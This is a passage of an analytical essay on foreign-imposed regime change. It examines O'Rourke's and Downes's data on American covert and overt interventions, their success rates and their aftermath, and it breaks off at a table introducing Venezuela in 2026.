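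Rwandan officers then held important positions in Kabila's army, and many Congolese resented it. In July 1998 Kabila ordered the Rwandan troops to leave. Within days Rwanda was supporting a new rebellion against him, and Kabila then armed some of the same Hutu fighters whom Rwanda had invaded to defeat. Rwanda had done little to build new institutions in the capital, so the case looks like a leadership change. But better Congolese institutions probably would not have made the presence of Rwandan officers popular.

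O'Rourke also acknowledges a broader version of the argument, in which the successor inherits the pressures that made the first ruler refuse. The political scientist Ryan Grauer discusses it in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of her book *Covert Regime Change*. O'Rourke belongs to the realist school of international relations, which explains what states do mainly by their power and need for security. Grauer writes that, on this view, a newly installed government faces the same structural incentives as the one it replaced and ought to behave in much the same way.

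O'Rourke answers that states attempt regime change so often that their leaders must believe it alters how the target behaves. Grauer reasonably finds this answer only partly satisfying. It helps explain why governments try regime change, but it doesn't show that their belief is correct.

Unlike the two-masters problem, inherited pressures can persist even when a ruler is secure at home. Strong institutions might protect the ruler from a coup, but they wouldn't remove a dangerous neighbour, settle a disputed border or end the economy's dependence on a rival power. The choice between leadership and institutional change should therefore matter more when the original quarrel came from the ruler's beliefs or the ruling party's ideology than when it came from the country's situation.

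Downes writes in his book that the amount of institution-building also affects the risk of later conflict between intervener and target. But he concludes overall that regime change does not make such conflict less likely.

The 2016 article drew two published replies, from Michael Poznansky and Ruolin Su. Poznansky's appears in *Correspondence: Friends, Foes, and Foreign-Imposed Regime Change* (2017), by Poznansky, Downes and O'Rourke. The difference between friends and foes affects how much the main result proves. Interveners sometimes overthrow a friendly government because they fear it will change sides. Friendly states have few militarised disputes to begin with, so regime change can't reduce the number much. If the number stays low, the intervener may have got what it wanted.

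Su's reply in *Correspondence* (2017), by Su, Downes and O'Rourke, concerns the outcomes of regime change. Militarised disputes are a narrow measure of those outcomes. Two governments can avoid threatening each other and still disagree about trade, military bases or votes at the United Nations. A new ruler who grants the intervener a base may benefit the intervener more than one who only avoids militarised disputes with it.

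The evidence on trade is little better for interveners. According to the Cato Institute review, trade between the intervener and the target country often stagnates or declines after a regime change because instability discourages firms from investing. In the Dominican Republic, the insurgency that followed the 1916 intervention led foreign sugar companies to cut back their operations in the region, and some stopped entirely. No American firm invested in Haiti for eight years after the 1994 crisis, although the intervention that year had restored an elected president.

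### What the choice of targets could explain

Hard targets could explain some of these results better than others. The democracy findings are the least likely to be explained this way because they rely on matching, which removes measured differences between countries, such as wealth and ethnic diversity. But matching can't account for factors missing from the data. The loyalty of the officer corps, for example, might affect both a foreign government's decision to intervene and the target country's later chances of democracy.

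The raw civil war figures do not adjust for risks that existed before the intervention. Poor countries with weak governments have more civil wars than rich ones, whoever rules them, and foreign powers sometimes join a conflict that has already begun, as NATO did in Libya in 2011. Some of the wars that followed regime changes would surely have happened anyway. Violence that follows the scattering of an army is easier to trace to the intervention, because the insurgents include soldiers whom the invasion drove from their posts.

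The same doubt applies to the violent removal of leaders. In a country with frequent coups, even a new ruler who came to power without foreign help is in danger. Some countries, such as Honduras, also appear many times in the data, so a few unstable states could strongly influence the averages.

The choice of targets could bias results on relations between the two states in either direction. Interveners tend to pick governments with which they have long-standing quarrels, and these quarrels might have continued under any ruler. But interveners also tend to act when relations are unusually bad, and such relations often improve somewhat with time, which would make regime change look more effective than it is. This second bias makes the choice of targets a weaker explanation for the lack of improvement in Downes and O'Rourke's results.

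The comparison between leadership and institutional change is the most vulnerable, because matching targets with countries that had no regime change does not make the two groups of targets similar to each other. The United States rebuilt West Germany and Japan after a total war, when their armies had surrendered and it had strong reasons to stay. In Iran and Guatemala, it relied on local forces and did not occupy either country. A fair test would compare countries that were alike in wealth, social divisions, political history and how their governments fell, but where the interveners then acted differently. There can't be many such pairs among only seventy cases.

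Interveners also sometimes turn to institution-building because a leadership change has gone badly. After the American-backed coup against Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam in 1963, his administration collapsed, and the United States tried to rebuild the state and fought much of the war itself. Cases like this would make institution-building look less effective than it is, because the intervener starts it only once the country is in trouble.

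## What makes a regime change covert

O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, defines a covert regime change as an operation to replace another state's political leadership in which the intervener does not publicly acknowledge its role. For example, the American government took decades to admit its part in the 1953 coup in Iran. An overt regime change is the direct and publicly acknowledged use of military force for the same purpose. This includes invasions and smaller actions, such as an air strike meant to bring down a government.

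O'Rourke uses "regime" to mean either a state's leadership or its political processes and institutions. She defines regime change as an operation to replace the effective leadership by significantly altering the ruling elite, the administration or the institutions. As in Downes's definition, the target must keep its legal sovereignty, but O'Rourke also includes support for regions seeking their own sovereignty. For example, American help for Tibetan rebels between 1958 and 1968 counts, although an independent Tibet would have left Mao Zedong in charge in Beijing.

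An operation is covert if the intervener does not admit its role, even if a newspaper exposes the operation or the target puts captured agents on trial. Generals usually hide their plans for an invasion, but the invasion is overt because their government announces it once the troops have landed.

O'Rourke says that her definition matches the one in NSC 10/2, a 1948 directive of the US National Security Council, but the two differ slightly. Under the directive, officials had to plan covert operations so that outsiders would not see who was responsible, and so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they did. This ability became known as plausible deniability. An operation with an unbelievable cover story falls short of the directive's standard, but it is covert by O'Rourke's definition if the government sticks to the story.

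Admitting involvement after an operation does not necessarily make it overt. In April 1961, CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy publicly accepted responsibility almost at once. O'Rourke still treats the invasion as part of a covert campaign, which seems right because Kennedy's government had planned to deny its role. The Iranian coup also still counts as covert, even though Barack Obama spoke publicly of the American role in 2009.

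Under these definitions, only overt regime change requires military force, so a government that openly pays an opposition party, or openly imposes sanctions in the hope of toppling a ruler, is attempting neither kind. O'Rourke's best-known finding is that the United States attempted 64 covert regime changes during the Cold War and only six overt ones. These counts include nearly every secret method, but open methods only when they involve military force, so they probably exaggerate how strongly American leaders preferred secrecy.

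### How O'Rourke counts cases

O'Rourke's data cover American attempts at regime change from 1947 to 1989. The six overt cases are North Korea in 1950, Lebanon in 1958, the Dominican Republic in 1965, Grenada in 1983, Libya in 1986 and Panama in 1989. O'Rourke chose the United States partly because declassified files, congressional investigations and journalists have revealed much about its secret operations. Nobody has comparable records for the Soviet Union or most other states, so the data can't show whether the United States used covert methods more than its rivals did.

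The covert cases include plots to assassinate leaders, coups, secret funding of parties in elections, attempts to start popular revolts, and support for armed dissidents. Support for dissidents, including separatists, was the most common method, with at least 35 attempts. O'Rourke also finds 16 efforts to influence elections and 13 coups. Assassination plots were the rarest. The CIA tried repeatedly to kill Castro and sent poison to the Congo to kill its prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, but none of the CIA's own plots killed its target.

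O'Rourke leaves out espionage, counterintelligence and diplomacy because none is meant to replace a leader. She includes propaganda calling for a government's overthrow only if the United States also tried something more direct. American anti-communist broadcasts and leaflets were so common during the Cold War that counting them all would have meant treating much of the world as cases of regime change.

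Each case is a campaign against one country, however many plots it involved. The United States encouraged three coups in quick succession in Guatemala, and O'Rourke counts them as one case. She says she also treats the assassination plots against Castro and the Bay of Pigs invasion as a single eight-year case. But her tables list Cuba twice, from 1960 to 1961 and from 1961 to 1968, presumably because she thinks the American motive changed from keeping a neighbour subordinate to fighting a Soviet ally.

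Counting campaigns prevents a country with many bungled plots from dominating the data. But the total still depends on how the coder separates cases. Thirteen of O'Rourke's covert cases, a fifth of her total, began in 1949 and targeted the Soviet Union, five of its republics and seven other communist countries in Eastern Europe. All were part of rollback, the American policy of trying to push back Soviet control, so a coder who counted policies instead of countries would record them as one case.

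Failed attempts count, and 39 of the 64 covert campaigns failed to bring an American-backed government to power. O'Rourke's lists of covert cases add up to 66, the figure O'Rourke (2017) also gave in *Article Review 76* before the book came out. The total of 64 appears to leave out two plans, for Syria in the 1950s and Grenada in 1979, that American officials abandoned before carrying them out.

O'Rourke includes a case only if at least three primary documents show that the United States tried to overthrow the government. This rule excludes some operations that may well have happened. Historians have good reason to suspect that the United States secretly influenced elections in the Philippines and Greece in the 1950s and tried to organise a coup in Iraq in the early 1960s, but O'Rourke could not find conclusive documents.

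O'Rourke also excludes coups that American officials knew about but did not help to plan or carry out. The best-known example is the colonels' coup in Greece in 1967. She concludes from the documents that the United States took no active part in that coup or in the 1976 coup in Argentina, though many people blame the CIA for both. She applies the same rule to Ecuador in 1963, Indonesia in 1965 and Ghana in 1966.

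It is a reasonable place to draw the line, because an intelligence service doesn't cause a plot by hearing of it. But O'Rourke concedes that some plotters may have been bolder because they expected American support if they won. So a country known for welcoming certain coups can encourage them without doing anything the data would record.

Chile is harder to judge. A few days after the 1973 coup, national security adviser Henry Kissinger told President Nixon, "We didn't do it. I mean we helped them." The Church Committee, a Senate investigation in the 1970s, found no hard evidence of direct American assistance to the coup. O'Rourke can include Chile without settling whether the United States helped, because her case is a campaign that began in 1962 and also involved secret election funding and a failed coup in 1970. She records the campaign as a success, which is easier to defend for the 1964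 election, won by the American-funded candidate Eduardo Frei, than for the 1973 coup.

Any such list may miss the most successful secret operations because they have stayed secret. O'Rourke answers that the CIA's internal reviews contain no cases that she missed. These include the "Family Jewels", a file on potentially incriminating activities that the agency compiled in 1973 and released in 2007. Former officials also told her that her list was complete. She suspects that any missing cases were small failures. This is fairly convincing for the United States, though it assumes that officials wrote down what they did.

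### Regime maintenance and the ruling parties

O'Rourke uses the term regime maintenance for secret help that keeps an existing government in power. Her example is the covert support the United States reportedly gave the Saudi royal family during the Cold War. Such help resembles covert regime change in its methods and secrecy, but it preserves the status quo, so she leaves it out.

This distinction is less clear in elections. An intervener that secretly funds an opposition party's campaign is trying to change who governs, but one that funds the ruling party's campaign seems to be doing what the United States did for the Saudis. Yet O'Rourke includes five campaigns in which the United States tried to help a ruling party keep winning: two in Italy and one each in France, Japan and Chile. In the European and Japanese cases, American officials feared that communists or other left-wing parties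 would win, and the CIA secretly supported their opponents.

O'Rourke gives three reasons for including operations that interfered in elections. She regards a free election as a scheduled opportunity for regime change, so interfering in one means interfering in the choice of a government, whoever holds office at the time. She also thinks that leaving these operations out would misrepresent American policy, in which they played a large part. Finally, omitting them would have made her argument look stronger than it is. She argues that covert regime change works best against weak and unimportant countries and often provokes resentment, but the operations in Italy, France and Japan succeeded in important countries and did the United States little harm.

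This last reason shows, to O'Rourke's credit, that she did not choose the cases to suit herself, but it does not show that they are regime changes. Her argument about elections matters most, but it seems to prove the opposite of what she wants. If an election is an opportunity for regime change, an intervener that helps the ruling party win is trying to prevent one. Her tables list "leftist parties" as the target governments in Italy, France and Japan, although those parties were trying to get into government.

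The Chilean campaign would belong in the data anyway, because the United States also tried to remove a sitting president, Salvador Allende. The other four look more like regime maintenance. Reclassifying them would leave 60 covert campaigns and lower the success rate from 39 to 35 per cent, so the choice affects the meaning of the term more than the overall results.

O'Rourke counts two American interventions in Lebanon as regime changes, the first covert and the second overt, although both were meant to keep a friendly government in place. In 1957 the United States secretly funded parliamentary candidates who supported the president, Camille Chamoun. The following year it landed 14,000 troops at his request, after a revolt against him. Chamoun left office later in 1958, and an American-backed general, Fuad Chehab, succeeded him.

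### Attempts and removals

O'Rourke's data and Downes's answer different questions.

| | O'Rourke | Downes |
|---|---|---|
| Intervener | The United States | Any state |
| Period | 1947–1989 | 1816–2008 |
| What counts | An attempt, successful or not | The removal of a leader |
| Unit | A campaign against one country | One leader's fall |
| Secret help in elections | Included | Not a case, since voters decide |
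| Total | 64 covert and 6 overt | 120 |

O'Rourke and Downes treat failed attempts differently. From 1954 to 1958 the United States tried to remove President Sukarno of Indonesia and his supporters by secretly funding his opponents in elections and then arming rebel officers. The army put down the rebellion, and Sukarno stayed in power until the late 1960s. O'Rourke records this as an unsuccessful covert regime change, while Downes has no entry for those years because no leader fell.

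The Christian Democrats were already leading Italy's government when the CIA began to help them, and they won the 1948 election. O'Rourke counts the campaign, which went on for two decades, as a success. Downes again does not count it as a case of regime change, because Alcide De Gasperi was prime minister both before and after the vote and no foreign government had forced anyone out.

O'Rourke codes Nicaragua as a success, while Downes and Monten leave it out because Daniel Ortega lost an election. They differ only over whether a vote under foreign pressure counts as removal.

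Downes and Monten's list includes the coups in Iran and Chile, in which the United States hid its role, so the two datasets don't divide neatly into overt and covert cases, although O'Rourke describes the list as a study of overt operations. The list omits failures, which makes it a poor guide to how often governments try covert regime change. O'Rourke's list can't be used to study interveners other than the United States or how the practice has changed over two centuries.

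### Operations that everyone knows about

In more than 70 per cent of the covert campaigns in O'Rourke's data, someone publicly accused the United States of interfering while the campaign was under way. These campaigns would be doubtful cases if secrecy defined a covert operation. They can still count as covert if the test is whether the intervener acknowledges its role, but then it is less clear what the intervener gains by staying silent.

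An accusation is not proof, and when people blame one agency for everything, even an accurate accusation can sound like a routine complaint. In 1971 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told Kissinger that people thought of the CIA whenever anything happened in the world. Kissinger replied that this was flattering but that the agency did not deserve it.

In many covert operations, the evidence of the intervener's role was overwhelming. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that scholars have confused whether the intervener's role is apparent with whether the intervener acknowledges it. An operation is plausibly deniable if the intervener's role is neither apparent nor acknowledged. If the role is apparent but the intervener won't admit it, they call the operation implausibly deniable. Their examples include the American paramilitary operations in Laos, Angola and Afghanistan,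 and Russia's initial denial that it had intervened in Ukraine in 2014.

They suggest defining covert action as unacknowledged activity rather than by plausible deniability, which is close to O'Rourke's definition. They also point out that a government's role may be apparent to some people and hidden from others. Soviet intelligence, for example, knew about many Western operations that the Western public had never heard of. Some writers use "plausible deniability" to mean a government's ability to deny its part in an operation, while others mean a president's ability to deny having known what officials were doing.

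Sometimes a covert operation works only if the target knows who is behind it. Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, said of the campaign in Indonesia that it was time to hold Sukarno's "feet to the fire". Such pressure would have been pointless if Sukarno had not known its source. Meanwhile, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was assuring Congress that the United States was not intervening in Indonesia's internal affairs.

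O'Rourke calls such cases "pseudo-covert" and places them on a continuum between secret and open action. A larger operation is more likely to bring down the government but is harder to hide. American aid to the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army began in 1979, and by May 1983 the *New York Times* was reporting details. The United States later gave the rebels Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which Soviet officers could easily recognise as American. According to O'Rourke, American leaders still went to great lengths to deny their role.

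American leaders had practical reasons to keep operations covert. Reporters covering an unacknowledged operation get no press conferences and cannot travel safely with friendly troops, so the public learns less about it. Even in 1987, after the Iran–Contra scandal and the congressional hearings, only 54 per cent of Americans knew that their government had been backing the rebels in Nicaragua. A president who keeps an operation covert can also avoid asking Congress for the approval that American law requires when troops are deployed for more than sixty days.

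Nicaragua also shows that acknowledgement is less clear-cut than O'Rourke's definition implies. In 1986 Congress openly voted to give the contras 100 million dollars after President Reagan had campaigned for the money, yet O'Rourke lists the whole operation from 1980 to 1989 as covert. A government can admit to paying rebels while hiding how far it directs them, or admit to helping them while denying that it wants to overthrow anyone. A stricter coder might say that the operation began covertly and later became a type that O'Rourke doesn't name, because the United States acknowledged its support but did not send its own forces to remove Ortega.

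The National Endowment for Democracy raises a similar problem. Congress created it in the 1980s to support political parties, unions and civic groups abroad. It is formally private but gets almost all its money from the American government. O'Rourke counts several campaigns that it helped fund, including one against Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, and calls the method pseudo-covert. But the Endowment's funding is on the public record, and the only thing that may have been unacknowledged in those campaigns is the aim of replacing a particular ruler.

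Plausible deniability is also a problem for O'Rourke's argument that governments choose covert methods mainly because an operation does them less harm if they can deny involvement. In the reviews by Rovner and colleagues, the international security scholar Jenna Jordan observes that most of the cases took place during the Cold War, when Soviet spies made deniability hard to maintain. She would have liked to see cases in which it was truly plausible. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, explains the choice through domestic politics, focusing on the stories about security threats that matter to the people who keep a government in power. These people may accept a denial even if no foreign intelligence service would believe it.

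### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Sometimes an intervener denies an operation and the other side also keeps quiet about it. In *Secret Wars*, Austin Carson finds that other major powers almost always detect a covert military intervention. He argues that they may still say nothing because both sides want to keep the war from escalating.

His main example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The United States discovered this but did not reveal it. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, the secret lasted until the government declassified intelligence documents about half a century later. Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, writes that such silence keeps hawkish citizens from demanding all-out war and lets each government show the other that it wants to limit the fighting.

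Carson's theory is about foreign involvement in wars, so it best fits regime changes in which the intervener arms one side. If the United States had openly declared it was arming the Afghan rebels to defeat the Soviet army, Soviet leaders would have been under more pressure to retaliate. O'Rourke gives other reasons a target may keep a rival's secret. It may want to plant its own agents in the operation, as North Vietnam did in the early 1960s. It may be waiting for the most useful moment to reveal what it knows. Or it may not want to admit that it has enemies at home, which O'Rourke thinks is why Moscow kept quiet about American support for Ukrainian nationalists after the Second World War.

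Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo, another political scientist, have also argued that a government can use covert action to show rivals and local allies that it is determined. O'Rourke, reviewing their article in 2017, found this persuasive but asked why a rival would not see covert action as a sign of weakness. It is cheaper and less risky than open war, so choosing it could suggest the government does not care enough to do more. In Guatemala, for example, American officials knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed, but they did not think the stakes justified one.

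Fear of escalation also cannot explain the secrecy in Guatemala, which had no means of fighting back against the United States. The political scientist Michael Poznansky's book *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), which he summarises in Lawfare, offers an explanation that fits such cases better. He argues that the United Nations Charter's ban on forcible intervention has rarely stopped American leaders from intervening, but has often led them to do so covertly, even when this made failure more likely. Notes to a Cato Institute interview with him refer to the "hypocrisy costs" of breaking the rule against intervention, which a government can try to avoid by hiding its role.

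A 1953 National Security Council paper on Guatemala fits this account. It noted that the country would be defenceless against direct American action, but warned that open military or economic sanctions would violate American commitments and destroy goodwill throughout Latin America. O'Rourke finds that in operations against the Soviet Union, its allies or countries that might join them, officials mainly wanted secrecy to avoid Soviet retaliation. In Latin America they worried more about their reputation. Carson and Poznansky therefore seem to explain different groups of cases.

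Secrecy lets an intervener avoid the political consequences of breaking international law, but the secrecy of a state's conduct "does not change its legal status", according to *Pragmatism and Principle*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*. If a government's part in a coup is an unlawful intervention, it remains unlawful when the government denies it.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a problem for Poznansky's argument. Responsible Statecraft objects that the United States had no authorisation from the Security Council, so his theory would predict a covert operation. One possible reply is that the Bush administration claimed authority under earlier resolutions and may have thought this gave it enough legal cover. O'Rourke's account of open intervention does not depend on legal cover. She expects governments to act openly when they care a great deal about the outcome, expect a quick victory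 and doubt that covert methods will work. In Iraq, the failure of American-backed plots against Saddam Hussein in the 1990s was a reason to doubt covert methods.

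## How often covert attempts succeed, and what follows

American-backed forces took power in 25 of the 64 covert campaigns that O'Rourke counts (39 per cent) and in four of the six overt ones. She calls a campaign a success if the people the United States supported came to power, whatever happened to them later. Lebanon in 1957 therefore counts as a covert success, although American troops had to land there the next year.

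Six cases are too few to show that open force works better. If one of the four successes had failed, the overt success rate would have been half. If overt operations had the same 39 per cent chance of success as covert ones, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of at least four successes in six attempts. American leaders also used open force mainly where they expected to win quickly. The two failures, North Korea and Libya, were the only overt targets that O'Rourke classes as Soviet allies.

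The covert success rate also depends on how campaigns are counted. The thirteen rollback campaigns of 1949 all failed, and counting them as one would raise the rate to 25 out of 52, or 48 per cent. It seems safe to say only that covert campaigns failed about as often as they succeeded, or more often.

### Success by tactic

The overall rate hides large differences between methods.

| Tactic | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
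|---|---|---|---|
| Secret help in elections | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Coups | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Support for pro-democracy movements in dictatorships | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Support for armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Assassination plots | 3 | 0 | 0% |

These rows add up to 75 attempts and 29 successes, more than the 64 campaigns and 25 successes in the data, because the United States often used several tactics against the same government. Guatemala, Nicaragua, Chile and British Guiana each appear twice among the successes.

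It makes little sense to ask which tactic worked in a campaign like the one in Guatemala. In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas invaded with about 480 followers, far too few to defeat the Guatemalan army. But months of American propaganda and sabotage had persuaded the army's officers that a larger attack was coming, possibly by the United States itself. They refused to fight and told President Árbenz to resign, which he did ten days after the invasion. The invasion would have failed without the officers, who might not have acted without it. O'Rourke credits the result to both support for dissidents and a coup.

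The CIA's plots to kill Patrice Lumumba failed, but a coup it supported removed him from power in the Congo in 1960, so the campaign counts as a success even though the assassination plots count as failures. Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic and Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam died during American-backed coups, but O'Rourke does not count their deaths as successful assassinations because American officials had not explicitly approved the killings.

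The tactics were also used against very different opponents, and arming dissidents has a very poor record partly because the United States did it where no other tactic was possible. An intervener can fund a candidate only if there is an election, and can back a coup only if some officers are willing. Against a communist state with a strong secret police, often the only people left to support were exiles and scattered rebels. According to O'Rourke, covert campaigns succeeded against 70 per cent of American allies, 43 per cent of nonaligned states and only 10 per cent of Soviet allies.

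Even the four successes with dissidents are weak evidence that supporting them works. It worked without another tactic only in Chad and Afghanistan, and neither operation stayed secret. The Afghan campaign cost about 6.6 billion dollars at 2015 prices, more than any other covert campaign in the data. O'Rourke dates it from 1979 to 1989, when Soviet troops left, but the government they had protected stayed in power until 1992.

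The success rate of coups in general provides a rough baseline for those backed by the United States. O'Rourke cites the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who found that 48 per cent of all coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. American-backed coups succeeded more often, in nine of thirteen cases (69 per cent). The difference could be due to chance, since thirteen coups with a 48 per cent chance each would produce nine or more successes about one time in ten. The CIA may also have joined plots that already looked promising. None of the American-backed coups in the data succeeded after 1973, which O'Rourke thinks may be because governments in poorer countries had become stronger.

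### When the favourite would have won anyway

Secret election funding has the highest success rate, but that rate is also the least reliable measure of what the intervener achieved. In France, Italy and Japan, the parties that the United States supported already had a steady lead in the polls. Their popularity made them attractive partners and also made them likely to win, a problem statisticians call confounding.

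A hypothetical example shows how misleading a raw success rate can be. Suppose a foreign power secretly funds one party in each of twenty elections. Sixteen of these parties are ahead in the polls and four are behind. Without the money, fourteen of the leading parties would have won and the other six parties would have lost. With the money, the same fourteen win, along with one of the parties that had been behind. The success rate is 75 per cent, but it would have been 70 per cent without the money, which changed only one result.

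Now suppose it also arms rebels in twenty countries, none of whom would have won alone, and two of them win. The success rate is only 10 per cent, but the weapons changed two results. In this example, arming rebels had twice the effect of funding parties, despite a much lower success rate.

Nobody can observe how the elections would have gone without American money. The money probably mattered most in Chile in 1964, when the United States paid more than half the cost of Eduardo Frei's presidential campaign, or about eight dollars per voter. The effect of American aid on pro-democracy movements is also uncertain. Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement, already had over nine million members by the time American covert aid reached it.

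### What happened afterwards

About half of the governments that came to power through these covert campaigns later fell to an assassination, war, revolution or coup. O'Rourke partly blames the problem of two masters. She also compares countries in the ten years after a campaign with countries where the United States had not tried one.

| Outcome within ten years | No covert campaign | After a success | After a failure |
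|---|---|---|---|
| Militarised dispute with the United States | 5.2% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Civil war | 19.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Mass killing by the government | 16.5% | 45.8% | 61.8% |

A mass killing here means that agents of the state deliberately killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group over a sustained period.

These percentages don't adjust for the kinds of countries the United States targeted, so O'Rourke also matched countries on factors such as military strength and past disputes with Washington for the first outcome, and on factors such as wealth and earlier civil wars for the other two.

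After matching, covert campaigns as a whole still made all three outcomes more likely, mainly because of the campaigns that failed. Successful campaigns had no statistically significant effect on any of the three. This doesn't prove they were harmless, because there were only 25 of them and their estimated effect was still to increase mass killing.

Successful campaigns did not make the target countries much friendlier to the United States either. Countries with a new American-backed government traded no more with the United States than before, and after fifteen and twenty years they voted with it less often at the United Nations. After failed campaigns, countries moved away from the United States and towards the Soviet Union in both their votes and their wider foreign policy.

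O'Rourke explains what followed the failures by arguing that the surviving ruler usually knew who was behind the attempt. This makes sense for disputes with Washington but is less convincing for civil war, because by her count 31 of the 39 failed campaigns involved armed dissidents. Giving weapons to rebels can start or prolong a civil war whether or not they win, and some of these groups were already fighting one when American help arrived. With these data, it is hard to separate the effect of failing from the effect of arming rebels.

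After matching similar countries, O'Rourke found no consistent effect on democracy across all the campaigns. Before matching, countries fell by an average of 0.79 points on Polity, a scale of how democratic governments are, in the decade after a successful campaign, while those without a campaign rose by 0.73. Six of the successful campaigns were coups against democratic governments.

### Why secrecy makes failure more likely

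O'Rourke argues that an intervener has to choose between a large operation and a secret one. A powerful government will usually fall only to a powerful opposition. If the opposition is weak, the intervener must supply more money, weapons and training, which means involving more people who might talk, change sides or already be working for the target's police.

Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several of these campaigns, estimated that a resistance cell of ten people in the Soviet Union had a 50 per cent chance of containing an informer. If every recruit carried the same independent risk, a network of fifty, still too small to pose much of a threat to the Soviet state, would have only a 3 per cent chance of being free of informers.

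Officials understood that secrecy limited what covert operations could do. During the campaign against Sukarno in Indonesia, John Foster Dulles complained that it had become "extremely difficult to do much more without showing your hand". Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's side of the Bay of Pigs invasion, later said it had been a major error to weaken the operation for the sake of secrecy that could not be maintained.

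Secrecy also weakened the planning. Officials gave vague orders so that nobody could trace them to the president, and few people had a chance to object. In 1973 and 1974, the committee that reviewed covert action approved more than forty operations without meeting in person. When a newspaper exposed an operation, the United States often abandoned it and the local people who had risked their lives for it.

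Leaders knew the odds were poor. Eisenhower went ahead in Guatemala after hearing that the chance of success was about 20 per cent, and said the low figure had persuaded him because it seemed honest. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended the Bay of Pigs invasion although he considered its chance of success marginal. In 1970 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, noted after a meeting with Nixon that the chance of success in Chile was perhaps one in ten, but worth taking.

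O'Rourke thinks they accepted these odds because they expected failure to cost little. In 2015 dollars, the Guatemalan campaign cost between $27 million and $62 million, while the invasion of Grenada, one of the weakest states in the world, cost $322 million. If a covert campaign costs $40 million and an invasion $320 million, then at O'Rourke's success rates the intervener would spend about $100 million for each covert success and $480 million for each overt one, even though covert campaigns usually failed.

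The saving is not always so large. The Bay of Pigs cost about 370 million dollars, more than the invasion of Grenada. More importantly, the calculation counts only the money spent on a failed operation, which is accurate only if the target never finds out. Of all the campaigns, the failed ones most clearly led to further conflict.

### Why Washington kept trying

In the reviews by Rovner and colleagues, Ryan Grauer doubts that a government weighing costs and benefits would have kept using a method with this record. The United States began fifteen covert campaigns against communist rivals in 1949 and 1950, and thirteen had failed by 1956. Between 1958 and 1961 it began three more, again relied on dissidents, and failed each time. In the last decade of the Cold War it started sixteen covert campaigns against various governments, nine of which supported dissidents. Only six of the sixteen succeeded.

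The dates of the campaigns make part of this record look less irrational. The first fifteen started so close together that officials could not have learned from their results. After they failed, the United States largely stopped trying to overthrow governments in Eastern Europe until it began helping Solidarity in 1981. O'Rourke codes three of the five campaigns that the United States began against Soviet allies from 1979 onwards as successes. American leaders seem to have learned something about when to try. Grauer's objection is harder to answer for the three campaigns around 1960, and for the continued reliance on dissidents, which had almost never worked.

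Jenna Jordan asks why leaders would accept even a small loss for a covert operation that would probably fail. In her reply, O'Rourke says that the United States was rich enough to fail many times and still win the Cold War, especially since the local forces it supported faced most of the danger. Covert action also let presidents respond to a threat without sending troops. Many operations began small, then grew as officials took on new commitments and found it harder to stop.

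She admits that misjudgement also played a part, including poor intelligence and exiles who exaggerated their support at home. Allowing for such mistakes probably makes her theory more realistic than one in which states always act rationally, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Almost any covert campaign fits if leaders go ahead both when the gamble is sensible and when they have misjudged it.

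In *Covert Wars, To What End?* (2019), Christopher Preble, then a vice president at the Cato Institute, doubts that Washington has learned even now. He points out that several generations of officials knew the odds, yet their successors tried anyway. He attributes this mostly to the political temptation to "do something", even when little is at stake. This agrees with O'Rourke's second reason, although she thinks leaders were also pursuing real security interests.

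### What should count as success

Jordan also argues that counting later military disputes does not show whether a regime change achieved its purpose, if that purpose is to give the target a government that wants what the United States wants. O'Rourke accepts the point but defends disputes and United Nations votes as reasonable stand-ins, because nobody can directly measure the preferences of dozens of governments over several decades.

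Jordan also notes that the aims of some campaigns changed. By O'Rourke's own account, American officials may have wanted some of the operations in Eastern Europe only to make Soviet control more expensive, or to keep resistance alive in case of war. If so, counting them as failed attempts to replace a government is misleading. They might have failed even in these limited aims, since Soviet and local security services infiltrated many of the groups and hundreds of people died. But they make up a third of all the failures in the data, so the 39 per cent figure depends considerably on what their aims were.

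### Hidden successes and other countries

Any successes that stayed secret are missing from the data, but it would take many of them to change the overall result. Fourteen such successes would raise the covert success rate to 50 per cent, and 53 would raise it to two-thirds, the rate for overt cases. If the three suspected operations that O'Rourke could not confirm all took place and succeeded, the rate would rise only to 42 per cent.

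Missing cases could distort the findings about later conflict more seriously. A government that never learned of an operation would have no reason to resent it. The successes that stayed hidden may therefore have had better results for the United States than the ones historians know about.

The percentages are much less certain to apply to other countries. The United States was far richer than most interveners and could withstand repeated failures. In the Western Hemisphere, its armed forces were on average 217 times as large as those of the countries it targeted. A smaller state trying to overthrow a neighbour's government would have more to fear from retaliation and might try only when the odds were good. Its success rate could then be higher, even if it was worse at covert action.

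During the Cold War, when the United States supported one side in a nonaligned country, the Soviet Union usually supported the other, and O'Rourke thinks their efforts often cancelled out. An intervener without such a rival might do better. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer, asks whether the pattern would hold for other states and technologies, and suspects that cheaper tools will bring more attempts but less influence.

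The conflict between size and secrecy should apply more widely, because any intervener that recruits more people gives the target more chances to discover the plan. It matters less for methods that need few people, or where local forces can carry out most of the operation.

American operations since the Cold War offer little evidence. The Obama administration combined open and secret efforts against Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and from 2013 the CIA armed rebels against Bashar al-Assad in Syria. Gaddafi fell within months, while Assad was still in power when the United States ended the Syrian programme in 2017. Both countries had long civil wars, but the fighting in each began before the American operation.

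## The two distinctions combined, and Venezuela in 2026

An intervener can act openly or covertly, and it can replace only the leader or also rebuild institutions, so four combinations are possible in principle. The table gives one example of each and omits restorations, such as Haiti in 1994.

| | Leadership | Institutional |
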